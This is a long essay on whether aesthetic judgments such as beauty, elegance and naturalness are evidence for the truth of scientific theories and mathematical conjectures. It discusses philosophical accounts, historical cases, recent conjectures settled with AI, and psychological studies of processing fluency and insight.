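McAllister explains such confidence by aesthetic induction. Scientists first judge theories by whether they agree with the data and predict new phenomena. They then come to like the features that the successful theories share, such as a kind of symmetry, being easy to picture, or resembling a machine. In this model, a community gives each feature a weight proportional to the success of the current and recent theories that have it, though scientists seldom notice they are doing this. Scientists then favour new theories whose features have the most weight.

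McAllister's main example is the nineteenth-century taste for mechanical explanations. Physicists had explained elasticity, the flow of fluids and heat by the motions of particles, and these theories worked well. In 1884 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told an audience in Baltimore that the test of understanding a subject was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. Physicists tried to explain light and electricity by wheels and vortices in the ether, but the models grew more intricate, and theorists such as Hendrik Lorentz found that they did better without them. The taste then faded, as McAllister's model predicts.

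Taste changes more slowly than success because the weight physicists give each feature of a theory depends on the record of many theories. Suppose that 16 of 20 mechanical theories have succeeded, and that physicists weight being mechanical by that success rate. One more failure would lower the weight only from 0.80 to 0.76, and twelve in a row would lower it to 0.50.

McAllister uses this delay to explain scientific revolutions. If a very successful theory has features that scientists have never liked before, their taste can't adjust in time. Some keep their old taste, and others abandon it because the theory is so successful. By this standard, he counts Kepler's ellipses and quantum theory as revolutions, but not Copernicus's astronomy, which kept the circles that astronomers had admired since antiquity.

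On this account, a physicist's sense of beauty contains information about what has worked, and could in principle help identify true theories. McAllister sees little evidence that it does so yet in any branch of science. He also rejects the argument that a beautiful theory is likely to be true because nature is beautiful. The gravitational field of a point mass is spherically symmetric, but a theory of gravity can't be spherical and only has to describe the symmetry correctly. Often our only reason to believe that the phenomena are symmetric is the theory itself, in which case their symmetry can't support it.

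He still thinks scientists are entitled to keep forming their taste in this way. If some aesthetic feature correlates with success, induction is as likely to find it as any other method, and if none does, no method will. Fu objects in *Beauty Leads to Truth* that this argument makes mistaken taste look harmless, when a community that follows such taste may spend many years on the wrong theories.

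### A defence and a repair

In *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?*, Kuipers supports McAllister and divides aesthetic induction into two processes. The first is an emotional process in which people tend to like things more after meeting them repeatedly, and Kuipers suggests that success strengthens this effect for features of theories. In the second, scientists notice that theories with a certain feature have succeeded and infer that others with that feature will too. Only this inference can make beauty evidence of truth, and only to the extent that the inference is reliable.

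Kuipers then shows how favoring a feature that scientists find beautiful could bring them closer to the truth. He treats a theory as the set of situations it allows, and the truth as the set of situations that are physically possible. A theory gets closer to the truth if it stops allowing some impossible situations without excluding any possible ones. Suppose that nature permits only symmetric orbits, and that an astronomer's theory also allows lopsided ones. Requiring symmetry would remove only impossible orbits and so bring the theory closer to the truth. If nature permits some lopsided orbits, the same requirement would exclude possible ones. Kuipers concludes that a beautiful feature can point to the truth much as a successful explanation can, but that scientists should trust it less, since they can't establish as reliably that the truth has that feature.

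Montano (2013) argues in *Beauty in science* that the history of taste doesn't fit McAllister's model. Mathematicians have for centuries successfully used proofs by cases, which divide a statement into separate cases and prove each one. If success made people like a method, mathematicians should like these proofs by now, but they still find them ugly. The standard example is the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. A computer had to check almost 2,000 cases. Physicists similarly complain that the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles, is ugly, though it has passed nearly every test.

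Some examples also support McAllister's view. He turns to mathematics in *Mathematical Beauty and the Evolution of the Standards of Mathematical Proof*, and Montano reports his evidence that mathematicians at first found negative, irrational and imaginary numbers repulsive and came to accept them as they proved useful. McAllister conjectured that computer-assisted proofs would gain in beauty in the same way, but Montano expects that they won't.

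To allow for tastes that don't change, Montano proposes a new rule:

new weight = (1 − R) × C × A + R × old weight

Here A is how likely an experienced person is to judge something with the feature favourably, C is a constant, and R, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the taste resists change. If a feature has a weight of 0.2, A is 0.8 and C is 1, the weight rises to 0.8 at once when R is 0, but only to 0.23 when R is 0.95. Montano suggests that some tastes resist change because biology partly fixes human emotions.

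The rule fits the history better but explains less than it seems to, because Montano infers a taste's resistance to change from the fact that it hasn't changed, and A is itself a measure of liking. Montano recognises that the rule also weakens the case for beauty as evidence, since under it empirical success doesn't directly determine what scientists like.

### Whether "beautiful" means beautiful

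A scientist who calls a theory beautiful may only mean that it is a good theory. Todd (2008), in *Unmasking the truth beneath the beauty*, suspects that many, perhaps all, such judgments are "masked" assessments of how well a theory does its job. *Fitting Feelings and Elegant Proofs* restates the argument as it applies to mathematics. An art critic can call a painting dull because it is symmetrical, but mathematicians don't seem to call a proof ugly because it is symmetrical or simple. Their reasons for calling a proof beautiful are much the same as their reasons for calling it good. The paper also argues that the feelings involved may be both aesthetic and part of understanding.

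If Todd is right, a correlation between beauty and truth may not show that beauty is further evidence for a theory. If physicists call a theory beautiful partly because it has already explained many observations, beautiful theories will be true more often than others, but their beauty will add nothing to the evidence from those observations.

Some judgments are hard to explain in this way. Dirac called quantum electrodynamics ugly when it was already one of the most accurate theories in physics, so he didn't mean that it was unsuccessful. The theory describes how light interacts with electrons, but its calculations produce infinite quantities, which physicists replace with finite measured values. Dirac thought a theory so ugly could not be right. Fu suggests that he was really objecting to a possible inconsistency, since he complained that it isn't sensible mathematics to neglect a quantity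 because it is infinite.

### Successes and failures

The best case for beauty is Dirac's own equation. In 1928 he was looking for a description of the electron consistent with both quantum mechanics and special relativity. The equation he found gave the electron's spin and the right strength for its magnetism, though he had put in neither. It also had solutions with negative energy, which looked like a defect. Dirac first tried to identify them with protons, but in 1931 he concluded that they pointed to an unknown particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson found this particle, the positron, in cosmic rays the following year.

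Dirac's success owed a great deal to the two theories he was combining, which physicists had already tested. Those theories left him few choices, so we can't tell how much his sense of beauty contributed. A similar difficulty affects his famous remark that beauty in equations matters more than fitting experiment, quoted in *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason* (McAllister, 1989). Dirac drew this moral from the case of Erwin Schrödinger, who had found a beautiful relativistic equation for the electron but put it aside because it gave wrong results for hydrogen. The equation later proved useful for particles without spin, but electrons have spin, so Schrödinger was right to doubt that it described them.

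Thomson's theory of atoms was beautiful too. In 1867 he proposed that atoms are rings of whirling ether, like smoke rings. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that such rings would last for ever in a fluid without friction, which would explain why atoms are permanent, and different knots in the rings might explain the different elements. The physicist Oliver Lodge wrote in 1883 that the theory was not yet proved but almost "deserves to be true". Physicists never managed to derive the properties of real atoms from it, and later gave up the ether as well. It was also the kind of theory that people with the period's taste for mechanical explanations would have found beautiful.

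McAllister's 1989 paper includes examples of beauty leading scientists to both correct and incorrect conclusions. Louis de Broglie was looking for symmetry when he suggested in 1923 that if light waves sometimes behave like particles, particles should behave like waves. Experiments supported him about four years later. John Dalton assumed that atoms combine in the simplest proportions, so he wrongly concluded that water has one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom instead of two.

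### The code without commas

Francis Crick, who later warned biologists against trusting elegance, had helped to produce a striking example of an elegant theory that was wrong. In the mid-1950s, biologists knew that cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid. They suspected that the order of the amino acids depends on the order of four chemical letters in nucleic acid (A, C, G and U in RNA). Pairs of letters give only 16 combinations, which is too few, while triplets give 64, which seemed too many. Biologists also didn't know how a cell could tell where each triplet begins, since there are no gaps between them.

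Crick, Griffith and Orgel proposed a single answer to both puzzles in *Comma-less Codes* (1956) and published it in *Codes Without Commas* (1957). They supposed that only some triplets stand for amino acids and the rest are meaningless. If the meaningful triplets are chosen well, a cell that starts reading in the wrong place will find only meaningless ones, so the message needs no punctuation.

This requirement limits how many triplets can have a meaning. AAA can't have one, because in AAAAAA a cell could find it in several places. The same is true of CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 triplets. These fall into groups of three that differ only in where one starts, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. If ACG has a meaning, the other two can't, because both appear in ACGACG when a cell starts reading one or two letters late. At most one triplet in each group can therefore have a meaning:

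(64 − 4) / 3 = 20

The limit can be reached by numbering the letters from 1 to 4 and giving a meaning to every triplet whose second letter is higher than its first and at least as high as its third. There are 2 such triplets with a 2 in the middle, 6 with a 3 and 12 with a 4, which makes 20. When any two of them are side by side, the triplets that straddle the join always break the rule.

Crick and his colleagues had obtained the right number without adjusting anything to fit, but they were cautious. Their first note opened with Francis Bacon's warning that nature is far subtler than argument, and the published paper said that their assumptions were too precarious to justify much confidence. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA made entirely of U to a bacterial extract, which then produced chains of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. UUU therefore coded for an amino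 acid, which Crick's code did not allow. Caskey and Leder recount in *The RNA code* that Nirenberg announced the result to a small audience in Moscow, and Crick urged that he present it again to the whole congress.

Biologists now know that 61 of the 64 triplets stand for amino acids, so most amino acids have several triplets. The other three mark the end of a protein. The cell starts at the right point and reads three letters at a time from there. In *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, Roth calls the code without commas the most beautiful false theory in biochemistry.

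Getting exactly 20 was weaker evidence than it looked, because theorists knew which number they needed and could try different schemes until a neat one produced it. The physicist George Gamow had earlier proposed that amino acids fit into holes in the DNA molecule, and Nautilus' *The Thrill of Defeat* reports that his scheme also gave exactly 20 kinds. By September 1956, Sydney Brenner had shown that it was wrong, because it would have prevented certain amino acids from being neighbours. Ignoring the order of the letters in a triplet also gives 20, with 4 triplets that have all letters the same, 12 that have two the same and 4 that have all different.

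### Why anecdotes cannot settle the matter

It is easy to find examples for every combination of beauty and success.

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judged beautiful | Dirac's equation, general relativity | Vortex atom, code without commas |
| Judged ugly | Quantum electrodynamics, Standard Model | Heisenberg's nonlinear field theory |

Dirac told Werner Heisenberg that the equation in the last of these theories was not beautiful enough to be fundamental, and physicists did not adopt it. To tell whether beauty is evidence, we need to know how many theories belong in each box, and one or two examples in each can't show that.

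Suppose physicists in some field have proposed 400 theories, of which 40 succeeded. Of the successes, 24 were beautiful, as were 120 of the 360 failures. Beauty's likelihood ratio is its rate among successes divided by its rate among failures, which is 60% divided by 33%, or 1.8. Now suppose historians remember all 40 successes but only 10 failures, 8 of them beautiful, because plain failures are less interesting to write about. The ratio would then appear to be 60% divided by 80%, or 0.75, and beauty would look like a sign of falsehood. If historians remembered mainly the plain failures, beauty would look like stronger evidence of truth than it is.

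Aesthetic induction causes a further problem, because scientists may come to find a theory beautiful after it succeeds. Suppose half of all theories look beautiful when new, whether or not they are true, so that beauty has a ratio of 1. If half of the successful plain theories later come to look beautiful, anyone who judges by present taste will find beauty in 75% of the successes and 50% of the failures, and calculate a ratio of 1.5. To avoid this error, we would need judgments that scientists recorded before anyone knew the result.

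A fair test would also have to account for how much effort each theory receives. Physicists work longer on theories they admire, and a theory with many people working on it is more likely to survive an early setback.

### Beauty and the missing particles

In *Lost in Math* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that a shared sense of beauty has misled her field. She says that for decades particle physicists chose theories for their simplicity, elegance and naturalness, and that experiments kept failing to find what those theories predicted.

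Roughly speaking, a theory is natural if it can agree with observation without extremely precise tuning of its constants. The mass of the Higgs boson, about 125 GeV (a unit physicists use for both mass and energy), seems to violate this condition. Quantum theory adds contributions to the square of this mass, and they grow with the square of the highest energy at which the present theory still holds. If the theory holds up to about 10^19 GeV, where physicists expect gravity to matter for single particles, the contributions are about 10^34 times as large as the observed square of the mass and would have to cancel to more than 30 digits.

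Supersymmetry offered a natural explanation for why the Higgs boson is so light. In supersymmetric theories, every known particle has a heavier partner, and the partners' contributions to the Higgs boson's mass largely cancel those of the known particles. This works well only if the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs boson, so many physicists expected to find them at the Large Hadron Collider. Experiments there found the Higgs boson in 2012 but have found no partners. In the simplest models, they have ruled out partners of the gluon, the particle that binds quarks together, with masses up to about 2,300 GeV.

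Defenders of naturalness say it is more than a matter of taste. Physicists can usually describe large things without knowing the details of small ones, as when an engineer calculates the flow of water without considering quarks. An unnatural Higgs mass would be a strange exception, because it would depend on what happens at energies vastly higher than its own. Similar reasoning has worked before. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee calculated that a proposed particle, the charm quark, could not be much heavier than about 1.5 GeV, because a heavier one would have too large an effect on particles called kaons. Experimenters found the charm quark later that year, with about that mass.

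Hossenfelder replies that physicists have no basis for calling the Higgs mass improbable. They would need to know how probable the other possible values were, and we can observe only one universe. The same problem arose with the biased coin. Naturalness also fails conspicuously for the energy of empty space, which makes the universe expand faster and faster. The observed value is smaller than the simplest natural estimate by a factor of about 10^120.

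Supersymmetry could still be true, because the missing partners may be too heavy for the collider to produce. Even the smallest supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model has about a hundred new adjustable constants, so its supporters can accommodate many results. The failure to find the partners does more to weaken the argument from naturalness, which was the main reason to expect them within the collider's reach. The heavier the partners are, the less they do to make the Higgs mass natural.

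Hossenfelder's argument that beauty fails as a guide in general is weaker. The hundreds of supersymmetric models share one central idea, so their failure is closer to one wrong guess than to hundreds. Most new theories in particle physics are false, whether or not they are beautiful. In December 2015, two experiments reported a slight excess of pairs of photons, and theorists wrote about 500 papers to explain it before it disappeared in new data the next summer. All the explanations were wrong, including the plain ones. Showing that beauty made matters worse would require comparing the beautiful proposals with the plain ones from the same years.

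She recommends that theorists work on real contradictions between established theories, as Einstein did when he found that Newton's gravity conflicted with special relativity. Fu reaches a similar view through a different argument, that consistency is the only aesthetic feature with a good record. But theorists can't use consistency to choose between two theories that are both consistent.

### The argument from a lack of alternatives

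String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, might unite gravity with the other forces, but no experiment can yet test it directly. The philosopher Richard Dawid, who trained as a physicist, asked in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) why so many physicists trust it anyway. He thinks that they have better reasons than beauty, and describes three:

- Physicists have looked hard for other theories that would do the same job and have not found any.
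- Earlier theories in particle physics for which nobody found an alternative, such as the Standard Model, went on to pass their tests.
- String theory has explained things it was not designed to explain. Physicists first developed it to describe the strong nuclear force, and then found that it contained gravity.

In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger proved that a failure to find alternatives to a theory can make it more probable. The argument depends on how many alternatives exist, including any that nobody has thought of. If there are few, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory they have is more likely to be true.

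We can see how much this achieves with some invented figures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a theory has no rivals, in which case it is true, and an 80% chance that it has nine rivals that are each as likely to be true as it is. Its probability is then 28% (20% plus a tenth of 80%). Now scientists search for rivals and find none. This was certain to happen if there are none. The effect on the theory depends on how often the search would fail if there are nine:

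| Chance of finding none of nine rivals | Probability that the theory is true |
|---|---|
| 5% | 85% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 95% | 29% |

A failed search for rival theories is strong evidence if rivals would be easy to find, but almost no evidence if they would be very hard to find. Even then, the theory's probability rises slightly, so Dawid and his colleagues' theorem still holds.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford had already given reasons to think that rivals are often hard to find. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that their successors accepted. For example, physicists relied on Newton's theory of gravity for more than two centuries, and nobody before Einstein had a good alternative.

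Dawid's second reason is meant to answer this worry, because a good record in particle physics would suggest that its theorists rarely miss alternatives. But to judge that record, we would need the same four counts as for beauty, including theories that seemed to have no alternative and failed. The ether is one example, since nineteenth-century physicists could not see how light waves could travel without a medium.

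Other critics object to calling any of this confirmation. George Ellis and Joe Silk (2014) warned in *Scientific Method: Defend the Integrity of Physics* that exempting theories from experimental tests would damage science. Carlo Rovelli, who works on a different theory of quantum gravity, points out in *The Dangers of Non-Empirical Confirmation* that string theory does have competitors. He also thinks the word "confirmation" misleads people, because philosophers use it for any rise in probability, while most scientists reserve it for very reliable theories. Dawid can reply that the rival theories of gravity don't attempt to unify all the forces, and he agrees that string theory still needs experimental support. The rise from 28% to 29% in the last row of the table illustrates Rovelli's point about the word, since it counts as confirmation for philosophers but leaves the theory far from what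 most scientists would call confirmed.

### Five conjectures settled in 2026

Mathematics provides another test, because mathematicians often say whether they expect a conjecture to be true long before anyone can prove it. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous conjectures, three of which turned out to be false.

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about functions built from polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if such a function changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. Mathematicians had proved this for polynomials of degree two, and in two dimensions for degrees up to 100. A warning came in 1994, when Sergey Pinchuk found a counterexample to a similar conjecture that let the factor vary as long as it was never zero. In July 2026, Terence Tao discussed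 a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture itself in *A Digestion of the Jacobian Conjecture Counterexample*. The counterexample was found with the AI model Fable and works in three or more dimensions.

Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946 is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős arranged the points in a square grid of a suitable size and got slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the number of pairs always grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. The main reason to believe him was that nobody had found a better arrangement. The best proof ruled out only growth faster than n^(4/3). An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and *The Decoder* reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

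The polynomial Hirsch conjecture says that one can get from any corner of a many-dimensional polyhedron to any other by following a number of edges that is at most some fixed power of the number of faces. A standard method for solving optimisation problems moves along such edges and is usually fast in practice, which encouraged belief in the conjecture. Warren Hirsch's original conjecture of 1957 gave an exact and very neat limit, the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos refuted it in 2010 with a polyhedron in 43 dimensions, but the known exceptions exceeded the limit only slightly, so the weaker version still looked plausible. In November 2026, Gil Kalai, who had worked on the problem for decades, announced an AI disproof of the weaker version in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

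Two of the conjectures turned out to be true. The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November 2026, says that, apart from some easily described exceptions, all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. It implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as a random process would spread them. Before the proof, mathematicians had checked more than 12 trillion zeros, and André Weil and Pierre Deligne had proved similar statements about related functions.

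J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed the Riemann hypothesis to be false. He saw no evidence for it, unless one counted that it is always "nice" when a function has only real roots. He had reason to distrust calculations, because in 1914 he had proved that a pattern in the primes that held in every known case must eventually fail. Aleksandar Ivić's *On Some Reasons for Doubting the Riemann Hypothesis* (2003) lists other grounds for doubt, including the existence of a function that has the same kind of symmetry as Riemann's zeta function but has zeros off the critical line.

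The other true conjecture is the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one fixes the other. Khot conjectured that no efficient method can always distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles in which almost none can. Like most claims of this kind, it assumes that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The best argument for it was how well its consequences fitted known results. One problem, for instance, is to divide a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. A method from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and if Khot was right, no efficient method can guarantee more. Many computer scientists still had doubts, especially after 2010, when Sanjeev Arora,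 Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an unexpectedly fast method for the puzzles. Scott Aaronson reported OpenAI's proof in *The Mathocalypse* in October 2026.

Few of these reasons concern beauty. Littlewood's remark about what is "nice" comes closest, but he made it to dismiss such reasons. Mathematicians relied mainly on special cases, related theorems and the failure to find a counterexample. This last reason closely resembles Dawid's argument. People had looked for counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture for 87 years and for better arrangements of Erdős's points for 80, but both searches would probably have failed even though the examples existed. Tao notes that anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample very quickly, but brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

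Someone who believed all five conjectures because they were famous and neatly stated would have been right about two. We can't get a likelihood ratio for neatness from this, because the list has no clumsy conjectures for comparison. The five also aren't a random sample of neat conjectures. AI systems may have settled the false ones first, because a single counterexample can refute a conjecture, while a proof has to cover every case.

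## Why some claims feel right

To count how often beautiful theories succeed, we need to know what people respond to when they call something beautiful or elegant. Psychologists have studied this mainly with mathematical proofs. Every valid proof shows that its theorem is true, so a mathematician who admires one and dislikes another must be responding to something else.

### What mathematicians call elegant

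For *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians, from doctoral students to professors, to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. The table shows how strongly the ratings for some of the other adjectives correlated with those for "beautiful".

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| Elegant | 0.75 |
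| Ingenious | 0.60 |
| Enlightening | 0.57 |
| Deep | 0.53 |
| Clear | 0.27 |
| Simple | 0.08 |
| Difficult | 0.08 |
| Ugly | −0.48 |

Inglis and Aberdein then looked for groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together. They found four, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Beautiful" and "elegant" were in the aesthetics group, along with "ingenious" and "profound". "Simple" was in the intricacy group, as the opposite of "dense" and "difficult". Mathematicians who called a proof simple were hardly more likely than others to call it beautiful.

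Many mathematicians believe that elegance and simplicity go together. Michael Atiyah called them more or less synonymous. Inglis and Aberdein suspect that this belief comes from how memory works. Simple things are easier to remember, so a mathematician who tries to think of a beautiful proof will tend to recall a simple one. Historians make the same kind of mistake when they remember only the interesting failures and generalize from those.

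If beauty and simplicity are separate cues, the Bayesian argument for simple hypotheses doesn't automatically support beautiful ones.

Each participant had a different proof in mind, so the ratings couldn't show whether mathematicians agree. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked a group of mathematicians to assess the same proof and found that they disagreed widely about its beauty, and even about its precision. This supports Hungerford's objection that loveliness is too subjective to guide inference.

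Some of the agreement that does exist may come from reputation. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein tested whether mathematicians conform to other people's taste. Kinnear and Inglis (2025) report in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?* that pure mathematicians gave a proof higher aesthetic ratings if they learned that it came from a well-known collection of beautiful proofs. If two mathematicians admire a proof for that reason, their judgements are not independent.

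### Matching arguments to paintings and music

Johnson and Steinerberger (2019), in *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, looked for a shared sense of beauty among people mostly without advanced training in mathematics. They showed 300 people four short arguments. One was the trick of adding the numbers from 1 to 100 in pairs, and another used a divided square to show that 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Participants rated how similar each argument was to each of four landscape paintings.

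Participants agreed more than chance would predict about which paintings resembled which arguments. If they had chosen at random, each painting would have been the best match for an argument about 25% of the time, but 37% thought the divided-square argument most resembled a painting of Yosemite Valley. Another group of about 300 people compared the arguments with piano music, and their ratings also agreed more than chance would predict, though less than the ratings for paintings did.

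Participants agreed only weakly in both cases. Johnson and Steinerberger report reliability scores of 0.93 for the paintings and 0.72 for the music, out of a maximum of 1, but such scores rise with the number of participants. Each group had more than 200 people, so the scores imply an average correlation between two people's ratings of only about 0.05 for the paintings and 0.01 for the music.

In a third study, participants rated the beauty and other qualities of artworks and arguments. In both cases, their judgments of beauty depended mainly on elegance, profundity and clarity. Training also seemed to matter. Mathematics undergraduates' rankings of the music correlated at 0.60 with those of participants who had studied higher mathematics, but at only 0.13 with those of the rest. The earlier report *The Universal Aesthetics of Mathematics* (Johnson and Steinerberger, 2017) had suggested that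 such intuitions are universal, but these figures don't support that. The experiments couldn't test whether beauty is a sign of truth, because all four arguments were correct.

### Beauty and the sense of understanding

Todd suspected that scientists who praise a theory's beauty are really assessing how well it does its job. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota had similarly thought that mathematicians call a proof beautiful when it enlightens them, meaning that they see how the theorem fits into the rest of mathematics. If Rota was right, people who understand a proof better should usually find it more beautiful.

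Kinnear and Inglis tested this with 146 undergraduates, who read Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain all the numbers between 0 and 1. Given any list, Cantor constructs a number that differs from the first number in its first decimal place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so it can't be on the list. The students rated how well words such as "ingenious" and "striking" described the proof. They also said how well they understood it, took a 12-question test and wrote a short summary. Doctoral students judged the summaries.

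Students who thought they understood the proof gave it somewhat higher aesthetic ratings (a correlation of 0.24). Actual understanding had almost no correlation with the ratings, whether measured by the test (0.06) or the summaries (−0.02). Inglis (2026), in *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don’t completely understand it)*, suggests that a pleasing proof may create a sense of understanding, accurate or not. Students could also like a proof more because they think they have understood it.

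These students were seeing one proof for the first time, whereas Rota was describing experienced mathematicians, whose taste may depend more on what they understand. The result is still evidence against treating a beginner's pleasure in a proof as a sign that they followed it.

### How ease affects judgments of beauty and truth

Psychologists use processing fluency, the felt ease with which the mind takes in a statement or object, to explain why people might confuse beauty, understanding and truth. In 2004 Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman proposed that people find things beautiful partly because they are easy to process. Symmetry, clarity, strong contrast and having seen an object before all make it easier to perceive. In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (2018), Schwarz argues that people use the same feeling to judge whether a statement is true. People are much better at noticing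 the ease than at noticing where it comes from.

In one experiment on beauty, Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz showed people simple drawings of objects such as a desk. Just before each drawing, they flashed an outline too briefly for anyone to notice. When the outline matched the drawing, people recognised the object faster, and other participants, who rated the drawings, liked them more.

Repetition is the best-known source of the ease that makes a claim feel true. Christoph Unkelbach and Christoph Stahl gave 71 students 120 obscure statements, half of them true, and asked which were true. The students had seen half of the statements 30 minutes earlier. They judged 58.7% of the repeated statements to be true, when only 50% were. The difference is about 0.65 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

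People also treat repetition as a sign that many others agree. In an experiment that Schwarz describes, participants watched a group discussion and estimated what percentage of people shared an opinion. They guessed 57% if they heard the opinion once, 67% if one speaker said it three times, and 72% if three different speakers each said it. One speaker's repetition provides no independent evidence, but it raised the estimate two thirds as much as hearing from three speakers did.

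The look of a text can also affect whether people believe it. Reber and Schwarz found that people were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the print stood out from the background. Hyunjin Song and Schwarz asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. When the question was in an easy font, 88% of people answered "two", missing that the Ark was Noah's, compared with 52% when the font was hard to read. Hard fonts may not help people think better in general, however. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined 17 studies of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers and found no benefit.

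The ease of thinking about a claim can be worthless as evidence for it. Eryn Newman and colleagues asked some people whether the singer Nick Cave was alive and others whether he was dead. A photograph of Cave couldn't be evidence for both claims, but it made people more likely to accept whichever one they saw, presumably because it helped them picture him.

*The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment* (Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer, 2008) reports a similar effect in arithmetic. Participants saw additions with dot patterns in place of numbers and had to decide quickly whether each sum was correct. When the patterns were symmetrical, they accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect sums. Easier counting alone would not explain this, because it would have led participants to reject more of the incorrect sums.

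Symmetry doesn't always have this effect. *Tonal Symmetry Induces Fluency and Sense of Well-Formedness* reports that listeners with no earlier exposure to symmetrical sequences of tones liked them no more than other sequences. They did prefer sequences with shorter gaps between the tones.

Ease doesn't explain everything that mathematicians admire either. Inglis and Aberdein found almost no tendency for mathematicians to call simple proofs beautiful more often than difficult ones, as they should if beauty were only a matter of ease. *A volitional account of aesthetic experience* offers one possible explanation, which is that easy things are merely pretty, and people find something beautiful when it is new or complex but they expect to grasp it. Surprise may also matter. Jochim Hansen and colleagues found that ease affects judgments of truth most when it is unexpected, as it would be in an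 easy proof of a famously hard theorem.

### When most familiar statements are true

Experimenters choose equal numbers of true and false statements, but people outside the laboratory may hear many more true ones. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that if so, it is reasonable for people to rely on how easily they process a statement when judging whether it is true.

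If encountering a statement makes it equally easy to process whether it is true or false, then among statements a person has already encountered, the probability that an easy one is true equals the share of those statements that are true. If 90 out of 100 are true, someone who accepts them all will be right 90% of the time.

In experiments, people accept only about 60% of repeated statements. If 90 of 100 statements are true, and people accept 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, they will correctly accept 54 true statements and correctly reject 4 false ones, so they will be right 58% of the time. They would be right 50% of the time if half the statements were true, and 40% if all of them were false.

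Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think that most statements people meet are true. Speakers usually say what they believe. Only one figure for the present height of the Great Pyramid is correct, while any number are wrong, so people should hear the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. Encyclopedias contain few errors. But these reasons apply best to claims that someone has checked. When nobody can measure the pyramid, the wrong figures may circulate as widely as the right one.

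The argument also does not show that ease is itself evidence of truth. Reber and Unkelbach assume that true and false statements are equally easy to process, so the likelihood ratio of ease is 1. The person is right so often because a high share of the statements are true, and someone who ignored ease and accepted every familiar statement would do just as well.

Ease of processing could still be a useful sign that we have met a statement before. A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper considered all possible statements, including the countless false ones that nobody ever makes, and supposed that 1 in 1,000 is true. The reviewer also supposed that a third of the true statements are easy to process, but only 1 in 1,000 of the false ones. The table compares this case with Reber and Unkelbach's, and includes an invented case in which advertisers repeat 10 false statements until all of them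 are easy to process, while only 30 of 90 true statements are.

| Statements considered | Share that are true | Likelihood ratio of ease | Probability that an easy statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements already met | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| All possible statements | 0.1% | 333 | 25% |
| Statements already met, with false ones repeated more | 90% | 0.33 | 75% |

In the reviewer's case, an easy statement is still probably false, even though ease is very strong evidence of truth. Most easy statements are true in the advertisers' case, but ease makes a statement less likely to be true. How often people hear a claim can therefore mislead them even in a society where most of what they hear is correct.

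Reber and Unkelbach noted that false statements might be harder to process because they fit less well with what a person knows. Psychologists have since tested this in five experiments with 712 participants. Participants found true statements easier to read than false ones when they knew which were which. They also found correct calculations easier to read and listen to than incorrect ones. But when they didn't know whether the statements were true, the true ones felt no easier, so the ease came from believing a statement rather than from its truth.

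Anyone who judges a claim they can't check by how easy it feels faces a serious problem. The claim may feel easy because it fits their existing beliefs, in which case the feeling adds nothing to those beliefs. Repetition or clear print can also make a claim feel easy, and that feeling may have no connection with the truth.

### Sudden insight

A solution sometimes comes to mind all at once, with a feeling of certainty that psychologists call an "aha" experience. In *Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often than Analytic Solutions* (2016), Carola Salvi and colleagues tested whether such solutions are right more often than those reached by analysis. In one kind of puzzle, participants looked for a word that goes with each of three others, such as "apple" for "pine", "crab" and "sauce". After each solution, they reported whether it had come suddenly or they had worked it out step by step.

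In the word puzzles, 94% of the sudden solutions were correct, compared with 78% of the others. When people had to identify an object in an unclear picture, the figures were 78% and 42%. In both cases, the odds of being right were between four and five times as high for sudden solutions. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people have an insight only when the mind has completed a solution, whereas people who work step by step can guess when time is running out.

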